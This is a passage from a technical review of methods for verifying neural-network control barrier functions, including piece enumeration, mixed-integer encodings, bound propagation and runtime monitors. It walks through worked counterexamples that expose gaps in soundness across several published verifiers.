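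Zhang and colleagues call such rejections false negatives because their own method accepts the candidate. But the two checks concern different claims. dReal was searching for a state where the nominal controller violates the condition, and the large negative derivative is strong evidence that one exists. The state it returned has h slightly above zero, so it is just inside C and probably very close to the boundary. If the same linear piece extends far enough, changing the heading by less than 0.004 would bring h to 0 and barely change the Lie derivative.

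A proof for a fixed controller also proves that safe inputs exist, because the controller supplies them. If a proof shows only that safe inputs exist, an engineer has to change the controller to use it. Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that picks the allowed input closest to the nominal one that satisfies both their condition and the inequality with α(h). At a kink, the filter solves one optimisation problem for each piece and uses the solution that changes the nominal input least. Its output may jump when the filter switches between pieces.

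The candidate may also violate the condition on the unsafe set at the state that dReal returned. The trunk has a radius of 0.2 and is centred at the origin, so the printed position, (−0.20, 0), is exactly on its edge. The paper counts the edge as unsafe, so h should be negative there, but it is 0.0033. The coordinates are rounded to two decimal places, so the exact position may be just outside the trunk. If it is not, the candidate violates the condition whatever the control input.

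## Exact checks by enumeration and mixed-integer programming

A ReLU network has infinitely many boundary states but only finitely many linear pieces. The condition that Ren and colleagues derive from the Clarke cone therefore comes down to a finite list of problems. On piece i, where h(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the verifier has to

minimise wᵢ·f(x) over the states x in the piece with wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.

If no minimum is negative, C is forward invariant. Papers call such checks "exact" because this condition is necessary and sufficient. But the result is correct only if the list includes every piece that contains part of the boundary and each computed minimum is the true minimum. Published algorithms do not always ensure both conditions.

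### Finding the pieces

Each piece corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive units. A network with 64 units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns, too many to try, but most match no state. One linear inequality per unit describes the piece for a given pattern, so a linear program can quickly determine whether the piece contains a state with h = 0.

In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues narrow down the patterns with a grid:

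1. Cut the state space into boxes and compute guaranteed bounds on h over each box.
2. Discard every box in which h cannot be zero.
3. In each remaining box, bound the input of every unit to find the units that may switch on or off there.
4. List the patterns these units allow and keep those that pass the linear program.
5. Find the combinations of pieces that share a boundary state.

The boxes cover the whole state space, so this procedure misses no piece. But with even ten boxes per axis, an eight-dimensional state space has 100 million boxes.

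*SEEV*, the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the grid with a search that follows the boundary. It draws a line from an unsafe state with h < 0 to an initial state with h > 0, and bisects the line until it reaches a piece that contains part of the boundary. It then flips one unit at a time. If a flip leads to a neighbouring piece across a shared boundary state, the search adds that piece and continues from there, stopping when it finds no new pieces. Ren and colleagues search in much the same way, but keep only the pieces that contain part of the boundary and do not need to list combinations.

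Following the boundary is much faster. For a two-dimensional system and a network with two layers of 512 units, SEEV took 3.3 seconds and the 2023 method took 631 seconds. For an eight-dimensional system and four layers of 16 units, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours.

The eight-dimensional runs measure only speed, because the unsafe set lies outside the state space. Both papers define the state space as a ball of radius 2 around the origin and centre the unsafe set at (−2, …, −2). The nearest unsafe state is 5.3 from the origin in the 2023 paper and 3.9 in SEEV.

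### The problem on each piece

For a system with inputs, the verifier has to show that some allowed input makes the Lie derivative nonnegative. If each input uₖ can range from −dₖ to dₖ, the best choice adds dₖ|w·gₖ(x)|, where gₖ is the column of g that multiplies uₖ. The condition on a piece becomes

w·f(x) + Σ dₖ|w·gₖ(x)| ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

If the inputs have no limits, only states with w·g(x) = 0 can fail. When g is constant and w·g is not zero, no state in the piece can fail, so the piece needs no optimisation.

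Kinks are harder to check because the input must also keep the state from leaving the chosen piece. Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma to find a state where no input works. Under the lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some nonnegative weights combine them into a contradiction. At the top corner of the diamond in the earlier example, the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0 and −u − 5 ≥ 0. Adding these gives −5 ≥ 0, so no u satisfies both. The solver searches for the state and the weights together.

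SEEV tries faster tests before it solves these programs. For example, if the Lie derivative under zero input is positive on every neighbouring piece, the kink is safe. These tests settle most kinks, and the SEEV paper reports time spent on them only for the spacecraft runs.

The 2023 paper uses a separate program to check that C contains no unsafe state, but this program minimises the function that defines the safe region only over states with h = 0, so it can miss unsafe states where h is positive. If h equals 1 everywhere, C is the whole state space, including the unsafe set, but there are no boundary pieces to check, so the candidate meets every hypothesis of the paper's main theorem. A candidate that is positive on an entire obstacle also passes if its boundary is sound elsewhere, because it has no boundary on the obstacle to check.

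The remedy takes almost no computation. If the unsafe set is connected and contains no state with h = 0, then h has the same sign throughout it, and evaluating h at one unsafe state determines that sign. Ren and colleagues include this step. The 2023 paper also reverses the program's two verdicts in its text, but its results suggest that the code assigns them correctly. Two fully trained networks passed, and two whose training stopped after three and five epochs failed because their boundaries cut through the unsafe set.

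### Minimums that are only local

When f is linear and the controller is fixed, the problem on each piece is a linear program, so any local minimum is also global. When f is nonlinear, a standard solver descends from a starting point and may stop at a local minimum that is not global.

Let h = x₂, with x₁ between −1.5 and 1.5, and let

ẋ₁ = 0, ẋ₂ = (x₁² − 1)² + 0.2x₁ + 0.1.

There is only one piece, and the Lie derivative of h is ẋ₂. A solver that starts at x₁ = 1 stops nearby, where the Lie derivative is about 0.30, so the candidate passes. But at x₁ = −1 the Lie derivative is −0.1, so a state that starts at (−1, 0) leaves C immediately.

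A local solver can therefore show that a candidate is invalid, but not that it is valid. Any boundary state with a negative Lie derivative on a piece that carries boundary is a counterexample, but a nonnegative local minimum doesn't rule out a negative value elsewhere on the piece.

Zhang and colleagues accept a candidate if the optimal values of their programs are nonnegative. They name a solver for the linear programs but not for the nonlinear ones, so readers cannot tell whether these values are true minimums. The programs for kinks multiply the unknown state by the unknown weights, which makes them nonconvex even for linear systems. A missed minimum at a kink could explain why the network with a boundary state at (−0.19, 2.91) passed, even though no valid candidate for the printed system can contain that state.

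Ren and colleagues criticise the 2023 method on this point and use a local solver only to reject candidates, where it is reliable. For nonlinear systems, they first run NLopt on every piece and reject the candidate if it finds a single negative value. If it finds none, they pass the pieces to dReal and accept the candidate only if dReal returns unsat for every piece. A δ-sat answer would leave the candidate undecided. They use dReal even for their two polynomial systems, where Z3 could in principle settle every case.

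The safety theorem in SEEV likewise assumes that dReal solves the nonlinear programs. To rely on a SEEV certificate, a reader needs to know that dReal or another global method handled every piece that the faster tests did not settle.

### Seven false candidates out of 24

Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems, and the table in the published AAAI paper marks seven of them as falsified:

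| System | State variables | Networks | Falsified | Largest number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 348 |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 15,558 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 | 11,522 |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7,728 |

The other 17 passed, and none were left undecided. One of the 11 networks with a single hidden layer failed, compared with six of the 13 with two hidden layers.

The 2023 method accepted five of the 17 valid candidates, all for Arch3, and none of the seven false ones, so its dependence on true minimums caused no wrong acceptances in this comparison. It returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the other 19 candidates.

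Ren and colleagues trained all 24 networks themselves, using the code that Zhao and colleagues released for their 2020 paper, so the seven false candidates are not published certificates. The 2020 method also includes a verification step, which might have rejected the same seven. The experiment is good evidence that training alone often produces a false candidate, which is a reason to doubt networks checked only on samples. But the rate of seven in 24 depends on the systems, network sizes and training settings, so it is weak evidence of how often other papers' candidates fail.

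The candidates fail even though all four systems are safe. In each system, the initial set is a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe set is a ball of radius 1 around (3, …, 3). The function h = 4 − ‖x‖² is a barrier function for each, because the distance from the origin is falling wherever it equals 2. In Decay, every state moves straight towards the origin, so a set that contains the origin in its interior is forward invariant exactly when it contains the line segment from each of its states to the origin. If a false candidate's set contains the origin, as the initial condition requires, its boundary must have a dent that some of these segments cross.

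### A boundary in two parts

A search that follows the boundary reaches only the part connected to its starting point. Ren and colleagues prove that their search finds every piece if the boundary is connected, but no step of their algorithm tests whether it is. They remark that verifying one connected component of C is enough, and that the search finds that component's complete boundary. The second claim is false for a ring, which is connected but has separate inner and outer boundaries.

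Let ρ = |x₁| + |x₂| and

h = 0.5 − |ρ − 1.5|,

which a ReLU network with two hidden layers can represent exactly. C is the diamond-shaped ring where ρ is between 1 and 2. Let ẋ = x, so that every state moves directly away from the origin. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.2 around (−1.5, 0), and the unsafe set consists of all states with ρ > 2.5. Both sets are connected. Since ρ grows exponentially, every trajectory from the initial set becomes unsafe within 0.73 time units.

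Suppose the search starts with the initial state (−1.5, 0) and the unsafe state (3, 0). The midpoint is (0.75, 0), in the hole of the ring, where h is −0.25. Bisection keeps the half of the segment on which h changes sign, and the next two midpoints, at x₁ = −0.375 and x₁ = −0.9375, are also in the hole. The search converges to (−1, 0), on the inner boundary.

The algorithm then follows the inner boundary through four pieces. The Lie derivative of h is 1 on all of them, because the motion carries states from the hole into the ring. The initial and unsafe sets do not touch the inner boundary, and h has the right sign at the two chosen states. The algorithm therefore accepts the candidate without checking the outer boundary, where the Lie derivative is −2.

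If the search starts with the unsafe state (−3, 0) instead, it finds the outer boundary and rejects the candidate, so the result depends on which states the algorithm happens to pick.

SEEV fails in the same way. It assumes that the initial and unsafe sets are connected and is meant to check the part of the boundary that separates them, which in this example is the outer boundary. But the printed algorithm stops at the first boundary piece it finds, which here belongs to the inner boundary. The grid in the 2023 paper covers the whole state space, so it finds both boundaries. For this reason, the grid method is worth running once on a candidate that a faster search has accepted, even though it is slower.

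Ring-shaped sets arise in ordinary problems. For example, a robot that must stay in a room and avoid a pillar in the middle needs a set with a hole in it.

The algorithm of Ren and colleagues does not test their theorem's other assumptions either, such as that h is zero only on the boundary of C. If h reaches zero inside C without becoming negative, as |x₁| does along the line x₁ = 0, the algorithm treats that line as part of the boundary and may reject a valid candidate because states cross the line. A trained network is unlikely to be exactly zero along a kink, so this problem matters less in practice than a second boundary.

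### How the number of pieces grows

Each unit in a single hidden layer divides the state space along a hyperplane. In n dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose n)

pieces. For 32 units this is 529 in two dimensions, 5,489 in three and 1,149,017 in six. Only some of these pieces meet the boundary, but their number also climbs steeply. Zhang and colleagues report the following for networks with two ReLU layers of 32 units:

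| System | State variables | Pieces at the boundary | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a polynomial benchmark | 2 | 58 | 15 seconds |
| Vehicle avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 1,324 | 4.6 minutes |
| Spacecraft approaching a satellite | 6 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |

All three candidates passed. For the two smaller systems, dReal could not verify comparable networks with smooth activation functions within three hours.

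Finding the pieces usually takes longer than checking them. In the spacecraft case, it took 3.4 of the 3.9 hours. The slowest run by Ren and colleagues took 8.6 hours for a six-dimensional network with only two layers of 12 units, and almost all of that time went into listing its 7,728 pieces. Listing took about four seconds per piece, compared with 0.06 seconds in the spacecraft case, so the time depends on the implementation as well as the number of pieces.

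The count also depends on training, so SEEV tries to reduce it there. During training, it picks out states where |h| is small and clusters them. It replaces each unit's on/off status with the smooth approximation 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where z is the unit's input, and penalises differences in status between states in the same cluster. This encourages neighbouring stretches of the boundary to share a piece.

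For the spacecraft and a network with four layers of eight units, the strongest penalty cut the boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627, and C still covered the same share of the safe region. With two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the penalty. With a weak penalty, the boundary had 204,175 pieces, which the strongest penalty reduced to 13,930. The penalty cannot make the check unsound, because it only affects which candidate reaches the verifier.

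Feeding counterexamples back into training also helped SEEV produce verified candidates. Over eight combinations of system and network size, with three runs each, it succeeded in 12 of 24 runs with counterexamples and in one of 24 without them.

### Encoding a ReLU unit with an on/off variable

Mixed-integer programming avoids listing the pieces one by one. It describes the whole network with linear constraints and variables that can only be 0 or 1. Take a unit with input a and output z = max(0, a), and suppose that a always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound U > 0. Add a variable s that is 0 or 1, and require

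- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a,
- z ≤ Us, and
- z ≤ a − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ a. Combined with z ≥ a, this gives z = a, which is possible only if a ≥ 0. If s = 0, z ≤ Us forces z = 0, and z ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly, and s can take either value when a = 0.

The solver starts by letting every s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and repeats. If the lower bound for a partly fixed pattern is nonnegative, the solver can discard every piece that fits the pattern without checking them individually. Unlike the local solvers above, it produces a lower bound that holds over the whole region, up to numerical tolerances.

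The check is unsound if l and U exclude values that a can take. If a can reach 2 but the program uses U = 1, no state with a > 1 satisfies the constraints, so the solver cannot find a counterexample among those states. Bounds that are too wide leave the check sound, but they weaken the linear programs and slow the search.

The same encoding can fix the search that misses the outer side of a ring. After the search lists the pieces, the solver looks for a state with h = 0 whose pattern is not on the list. For each listed pattern, one linear constraint requires at least one s to differ from it. If the solver finds no such state in the region, the list is complete. States on kinks have several patterns, so some solutions will be states the search already covered, with patterns not yet listed. The verifier has to add these patterns to the list and run the solver again.

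### Exact in discrete time, approximate in continuous time

Suppose the system moves in steps, x⁺ = F(x), where F is piecewise linear. A linear system with a ReLU network as its controller is one example. The set C is forward invariant exactly when

h(F(x)) ≥ 0 at every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

The mixed-integer program contains one copy of the network for h(x), the constraints for F, and a second copy of the network for h(x⁺). It minimises h(x⁺) over all x with h(x) ≥ 0. Every function is piecewise linear, so in exact arithmetic the program decides the condition without approximation. It involves no gradient, so kinks need no special treatment.

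The program has to cover all of C, not just its boundary, because a single step can go from the interior of C to a point outside it. For example, if x⁺ = 2 − 2|x| and C = [−1, 1], both endpoints move to 0, which is in C, but 0 moves to 2, which is outside C.

Continuous time brings the gradient back. For a network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = d + Σ cⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x + eⱼ),

the Lie derivative is Σ cⱼsⱼ(vⱼ·f(x)), where sⱼ is the on/off variable of unit j. If f is linear, each term is an on/off variable times a bounded linear expression, and constraints like those above can encode that product exactly.

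Even then the check is not quite exact, because the program can set s freely at a kink, which may produce a gradient that belongs to no linear piece. When the controller is fixed, these extra gradients can only cause rejections.

A nonlinear f does not fit into linear constraints, so it needs an approximation, and the verdict depends on how the verifier treats the error. Suppose the Lie derivative along some part of the boundary is

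x² − x + 0.2, for x between 0 and 1.

On the interval [0, 1], the Lie derivative x² − x + 0.2 equals −0.05 at x = 0.5, so the candidate is false. If the program replaces x² with x, the straight line through its endpoints, the expression becomes 0.2 everywhere and the candidate passes. The sound version instead bounds x² between x − 0.25 and x. This gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the Lie derivative, so the program does not accept the candidate.

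However, the sound version may reject a true condition. For example, for x² ≥ 0 it allows a value of −0.25 at x = 0. Splitting each interval in half cuts the error to a quarter but increases the number of cases.

According to Ren and colleagues, the 2022 paper by Qingye Zhao and others takes this sound route by enclosing the Lie derivative. If the bounds are correct, an acceptance is a proof. The check is still approximate, because it may reject a function only because the enclosure is too loose.

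*Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates for Hybrid Systems* (2021) concerns systems that need one check at jumps, where the dynamics switch, and another between jumps. The condition at a jump compares the barrier function h before and after it, and a mixed-integer program can decide this exactly if the jump is piecewise linear. The condition between jumps is on the Lie derivative of h. The second hidden layer adds products of binary variables to the gradient, but each product p = st can be encoded exactly with the constraints p ≥ 0, p ≥ s + t − 1, p ≤ s and p ≤ t. The extra layer therefore adds variables but no approximation error. Nonlinear dynamics between jumps do add such error, regardless of the number of layers.

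## Bounds computed region by region

Mixed-integer programs enclose the nonlinear dynamics but keep every ReLU unit exact, which becomes slow as networks grow. Bound propagation encloses the network as well. It computes guaranteed bounds on h over a whole region of states, then on the gradient of h, then on the Lie derivative, and splits any region where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the barrier conditions hold. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, and a graphics processor can handle many regions at once.

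### Bounds on the value of h

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which dReal also uses. Take

h(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), for x between −1 and 1.

The true values of h run from 0 to 1. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on x, so it gives only −1 ≤ h ≤ 2.

Linear bounds keep this dependence by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. Here the first unit is always active and equals x + 1. The second lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2, so

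h ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

Most of the work below builds on CROWN, a 2018 algorithm that carries such lines through every layer. To compute a lower bound on the next layer, CROWN multiplies positive weights by the lower line and negative weights by the upper one.

The result is sound only if the lower line stays below the curve and the upper line stays above it. This is easy to get wrong for tanh, because the curve bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Suppose a unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 5. The tangent at −0.1 starts out below the curve, but at an input of 2 it has reached 1.98, while tanh is 0.96. The preprint by Vertovec and colleagues uses the tangent at the lower end as the lower line for every range that contains zero. For small ranges, this fails whenever the upper end is more than about twice as far from zero as the lower end. A program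 that used these lines would be unsound, although the error shrinks quickly as regions get smaller, and the released code may use other lines.

### Bounds on the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of h is a product of the weight matrices and the derivatives of the activation functions. The first pass gives a range for each unit's input, which in turn gives a range for its derivative. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at z = 0, so if z is between −0.5 and 1, the derivative is between 0.42 and 1. For a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign, the range is 0 to 1, which also covers the kink at z = 0 when the controller is fixed.

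Hu and colleagues work with ReLU networks, so their gradient bounds are constant within each region. Vertovec and colleagues bound each derivative by linear functions of the state, which preserves some information about how the gradient varies within the region.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LightCROWN, which uses constants for smooth networks too. LightCROWN computes the exact range of each unit's derivative, as in the tanh example, whereas earlier tools bounded it with looser lines. A different group developed SEEV and the 2023 exact method.

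The printed algorithm then multiplies these ranges backwards through the layers with a rule that assumes no derivative is negative. This holds for tanh, the only activation function in the experiments, but the paper also recommends the approach for Swish, whose derivative falls to about −0.1. If a derivative ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and the factor it multiplies ranges from 1 to 2, their product can be −0.2, but the rule gives a lower bound of −0.1. The printed algorithm is therefore unsound for Swish networks with more than one hidden layer.

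### Bounds on the gradient times the dynamics

The Lie derivative is a sum of products, each an entry of the gradient times the corresponding entry of the velocity, and both factors vary over the region. To bound the velocity, a verifier can linearise the dynamics at the region's centre and add an error term based on a bound on their second derivatives.

Suppose one product has the factors p = 1 + t and q = −1 + 4t, with t between 0 and 1. Then p is between 1 and 2 and q is between −1 and 3, so interval arithmetic gives pq ≥ −2. This bound multiplies the highest p by the lowest q, which occur at different values of t.

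McCormick bounds avoid this. Since p ≥ 1 and q ≥ −1, the product (p − 1)(q + 1) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ q − p + 1 = −1 + 3t.

The right-hand side is lowest at t = 0, where it equals −1, the true minimum of pq. Similarly, the upper limits give (2 − p)(3 − q) ≥ 0, which yields a second bound, pq ≥ 2q + 3p − 6 = −5 + 11t, that is much worse here.

Both bounds are valid, so any weighted average of them is too. Vertovec and colleagues give them equal weight in all their experiments. In this example the average is −3 + 7t, whose minimum of −3 is worse than the interval bound. But it improves faster as the region shrinks around the minimum:

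| Range of t | Interval bound | Average of the McCormick bounds | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 to 1/2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0 to 1/4 | −1.25 | −1.125 | −1 |

Halving a region's width halves the interval error and cuts the McCormick error to a quarter, so McCormick bounds require much less splitting when a condition holds only narrowly.

A control input u adds one more step. If u ranges from −1 to 1 and its coefficient in the Lie derivative is v, the best input contributes |v|. If v is known only to lie between v_L and v_U, the larger of v_L and −v_U is a valid lower bound on |v|. Replacing v_U with v_L in this formula would be unsound. For example, if v_L = −1 and the true v is 0, the formula would give 1, although no input contributes more than 0.

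### Splitting undecided regions

Let q(x) ≥ 0 now be the whole condition to prove, such as the inequality with α(h). For each region, the verifier

1. accepts the region if the upper bound on h is negative, since the region then lies outside C,
2. otherwise accepts it if it contains no unsafe state and the lower bound on q is nonnegative,
3. rejects the candidate if the bounds prove that some state violates a condition, and
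4. splits the region if none of these applies.

If the verifier accepts every region and the regions cover the state space, the barrier conditions hold at every state. Loose bounds cause extra splitting but never make the verifier accept a region that violates the conditions, so the check is sound.

The verifier may never finish, however. Suppose it splits intervals in half and has to prove that (t − 1/3)² ≥ 0 for t between 0 and 1, which is true. No split falls exactly on 1/3, so one interval always has 1/3 in its interior. On that interval, p = t − 1/3 takes both signs, and the McCormick bounds on p·p allow a negative value. After ten rounds of splitting, the verifier has certified 1,023 of 1,024 intervals, but it can never certify the interval that contains 1/3.

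Lowering the function by 0.00000001 makes the condition false. The verifier still certifies 1,023 of the 1,024 intervals after ten rounds, the same share as when the condition was true.

If q exceeds zero by some margin throughout the region that matters, the bounds eventually become tight enough for the check to finish. The number of regions may still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

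### Verification inside training

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) runs such a verifier every 20 epochs during training. The verifier splits undecided boxes down to a minimum size and adds the centres of those that remain to the training data. The paper calls these centres counterexamples, and although the condition may well hold there, this does no harm, as with dReal's false counterexamples.

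They tested the method on an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a network with 36 tanh units. After 200 epochs on a fixed data set, the network still violated the inequality at some states. With the verifier in the loop, every box passed after 240 epochs, and the whole process took 1,214 seconds. With an SMT solver instead, they reached the limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds without a proof.

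The pendulum result is a claim about every state, and Wang and colleagues correctly describe the method as sound but not complete. The method's weak point is the bound on the dynamics, which they allow to come from either Taylor models or sampling. Sampling can miss the extreme velocities and give a bound that is too narrow. Wang and colleagues state that their argument needs true outer bounds, but they don't say which option they used for the pendulum. Valid bounds would be easy to compute in this case because the pendulum's only nonlinear term is a sine.

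They also omit the requirement that the gradient be nonzero on the boundary. The omission is harmless here because they verify the inequality over the whole admissible region and show that h is negative on that region's edge. The inequality therefore also holds just outside C, where it prevents h from becoming negative. They justify the omission by arguing that tanh has a positive derivative and that exact cancellation will almost never happen, but this argument is weak because the gradient of any smooth h is zero wherever h peaks inside C.

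In the paper's second task, which has four state variables, a point robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. The paper reports that the robot had no unsafe trajectories while it learned with the barrier function as a filter, but it reports no verification result for this task. Covering the permitted positions and speeds would take about 5.6 billion boxes of the minimum size. The paper refers to "provided safety guarantees" when it discusses this task, but its evidence comes from simulation.

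### Larger tanh networks

Vertovec and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the L4DC conference in 2026, verify networks after training. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and split undecided ones along their longest edge. A linear bound takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking a simplex in four dimensions means evaluating the bound at five points. They certified 100% of the state space for all six of their tanh networks:

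| System | Units per hidden layer | Regions | Time | Time for dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no comparison |
| Cart-Pole | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

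dReal received exactly the same networks, so the comparison is fair, and it accepted both of the candidates that it finished. Those two results therefore do not depend on the lines that enclose tanh. The other four do. Only 2D-Control and Cart-Pole have control inputs, so errors in the bound on the input term could not affect the rest.

Cart-Pole, which has four state variables, needed more than 100 times as many regions as any other system. Darboux needed few regions, but each took about 16 milliseconds, compared with 0.7 for Cart-Pole, because the Darboux network is much larger. The method therefore scales better with network size than with the number of state variables.

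The 100% figures mean that the checked formula holds, but the formula doesn't imply everything that the paper's theorem claims. It requires h to be negative at unsafe states, but not at the edge of the state space. In 2D-Control, x₂ ranges from −2 to 2 and follows

ẋ₂ = −x₂² + u₂, with u₂ between −0.5 and 0.5.

Once x₂ is below about −0.71, it keeps falling until it passes −2, whatever the input. So no controller can keep a set inside the state space invariant if the set contains such a state. Training rewards a positive h at every safe state, so C very probably contains many of these states, in which case it is not invariant. The trajectories from these states are still safe, because they move away from the obstacle, a disc of radius 0.3 around (1.5, 0).

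In Cart-Pole the same gap could affect safety. The only unsafe states are those where the cart is more than 2 metres from the centre, and the state space ends where the pole leans by 30 degrees. The formula does not rule out the pole tipping further, and once it does, the proof no longer covers the position of the cart. Requiring h to be negative on the edges of the state space would close the gap but make the set smaller.

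### Certified shares below 100%

Hu and colleagues cover the boundary of C with boxes and report a "verified rate", the share of boxes that pass. They correctly call their framework incomplete, and report a rate 20% higher than that of earlier interval-based methods. A higher rate is evidence of tighter bounds, but it proves that C is invariant only if it reaches 100%.

The disc example from the discussion of sampling shows why. On the unit circle, the Lie derivative is 2 − 2.002x₁, which is negative only along an arc at the right-hand edge that makes up 1.4% of the boundary. A perfect verifier would certify the other 98.6%, yet every trajectory leaves the disc through or near the arc.

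Hu and colleagues also assume that C contains no unsafe state, on the grounds that one can always subtract a constant from h to shrink C. The invariance check has to follow this subtraction, because shrinking C creates a new boundary. For example, let ẋ = x(0.5 − x²) and h = 1 − x². The motion points inwards at x = ±1, so C is invariant. Subtracting 0.75 from h shrinks C to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, where the motion points outwards at both ends, so the smaller set is not invariant.

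LightCROWN also certifies boxes along the boundary. Its highest shares came from networks trained on worst-case states near each sample, with α = 0:

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Cells per axis | CROWN | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 600 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Dubins car | 3 | 64 | 50 | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 6 | 37.5% | 92.8% |

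The gains over CROWN are substantial for the car and the quadrotor. However, no network in the tables has a share of 100%, so LightCROWN proved none of these sets invariant. A reader could easily take the abstract's claim that the method "improves verification success rates up to 100%" to mean that some networks passed completely. The wording elsewhere in the paper is "by up to 100%", which suggests a relative improvement.

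The paper errs in the other direction when a region stays undecided. Its algorithm returns "UNSAFE", and Zhang and colleagues describe the region as violating the condition. The correct verdict is "unknown", because the bounds may just be too loose.

The shares also depend on the grid. For the quadrotor, LightCROWN's share fell from 92.8% at α = 0 to 44.7% at α = 0.5. The choice of α makes no difference on the boundary itself, where α(h) is zero, but the boxes also include states with negative h, where a larger α makes the inequality harder to satisfy. With only six cells per axis, the boxes are wide, so much of the drop may come from their width rather than from the candidate.

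Tighter bounds on each unit's derivative do not always give a tighter final bound, either. For the Dubins car with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN certified 47.9% of the boxes and CROWN 50.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that CROWN's bounds on the Lie derivative are more spread out, with some further on the safe side of zero. If so, CROWN's bounds were tighter in those boxes. A plausible reason is that constant bounds, unlike linear ones, discard how the derivative varies with the state.

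Even a share of 100% would not be a proof with LightCROWN's method of finding the boundary. It keeps a grid cell only if h has different signs at the cell's corners, on the assumption that h is "approximately monotonic" within small regions. Consider a cell that extends from −0.5 to 0.5 in both directions, with

h = x₁² + x₂² − 0.1 and ẋ = −x.

The search discards the cell because h is 0.4 at all four corners. But h is negative in a disc around the origin, and every trajectory in C moves toward the origin and so leaves C. h is also positive at the corners of every other cell, so the search finds nothing to check and the algorithm returns "SAFE".

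A wide cell is more likely to contain such a feature, and the quadrotor's cells each span a sixth of the range of every variable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the search to Hu and colleagues, whose paper describes the boxes as covering every state where h = 0. The fix is to compute bounds on h over each cell and discard the cell only if the bounds exclude zero, which takes little computation.

### Checking only the region ahead

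A verifier that cannot cover the whole state space in advance can instead check the part that the system is about to enter. Henzinger and colleagues do this with a monitor that runs alongside the system and requires no knowledge of the controller. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach from its current state within a short time T, and verifies the barrier conditions there.

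The region the system can reach within time T is usually tiny compared with the state space. If the system's speed is at most M, that region lies within a ball of radius MT around the current state. The monitor can ignore a faulty part of the boundary that the system never approaches, even though that fault would prevent a proof for the whole state space. In a case study with ReLU control barrier functions, Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor detected safety violations and incorrect certificates in time and with little overhead.

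Each successful check guarantees safety only until time T has passed. It does not guarantee that the next check will succeed, or that the system will still be able to avoid danger if that check fails. In the disc example, the trajectory from the centre leaves after about 6.9 time units, but the inequality with α(h) fails along it from about time 6.2, when x₁ passes 0.999. A monitor that checked this inequality exactly 0.5 time units ahead would raise its first alarm at about time 5.7, 1.2 time units before the exit. The warning could not prevent the exit because that system has no control input.

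For a system with inputs, an alarm is useful if a backup controller can bring the system to safety from any state where the alarm occurs. A monitor that looks half a second ahead is of little use in a car that needs three seconds to stop. Proving that the backup always works from the alarm states requires a separate invariant set, but a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a halt may have one that is much easier to verify than a neural network.

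## Rounding errors, solver tolerances and faulty verifiers

The soundness arguments above assume that the verifier calculates exactly and that its code follows the published algorithm. Most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and optimisation solvers tolerate small constraint violations. The code can also contain bugs. Any of these can make a verifier accept a false candidate even though its method is sound.

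The effect of an error depends on its direction. If an error adds states that don't exist, or makes a lower bound too low, the verifier may raise a false alarm, which we can detect by evaluating the condition at the reported state. Errors that remove real states, or make a lower bound too high, may lead the verifier to report that no counterexample exists when one does. We can't tell from the verifier's answer that such a proof is false.

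### Rounding

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound on the Lie derivative as

−1 − 2²⁴ + 2²⁴.

The correct value is −1. The computer works from left to right and gets −2²⁴ and then 0, so the non-strict condition passes. Double precision has 53 binary digits and gives the right answer here, but it fails in the same way if 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴.

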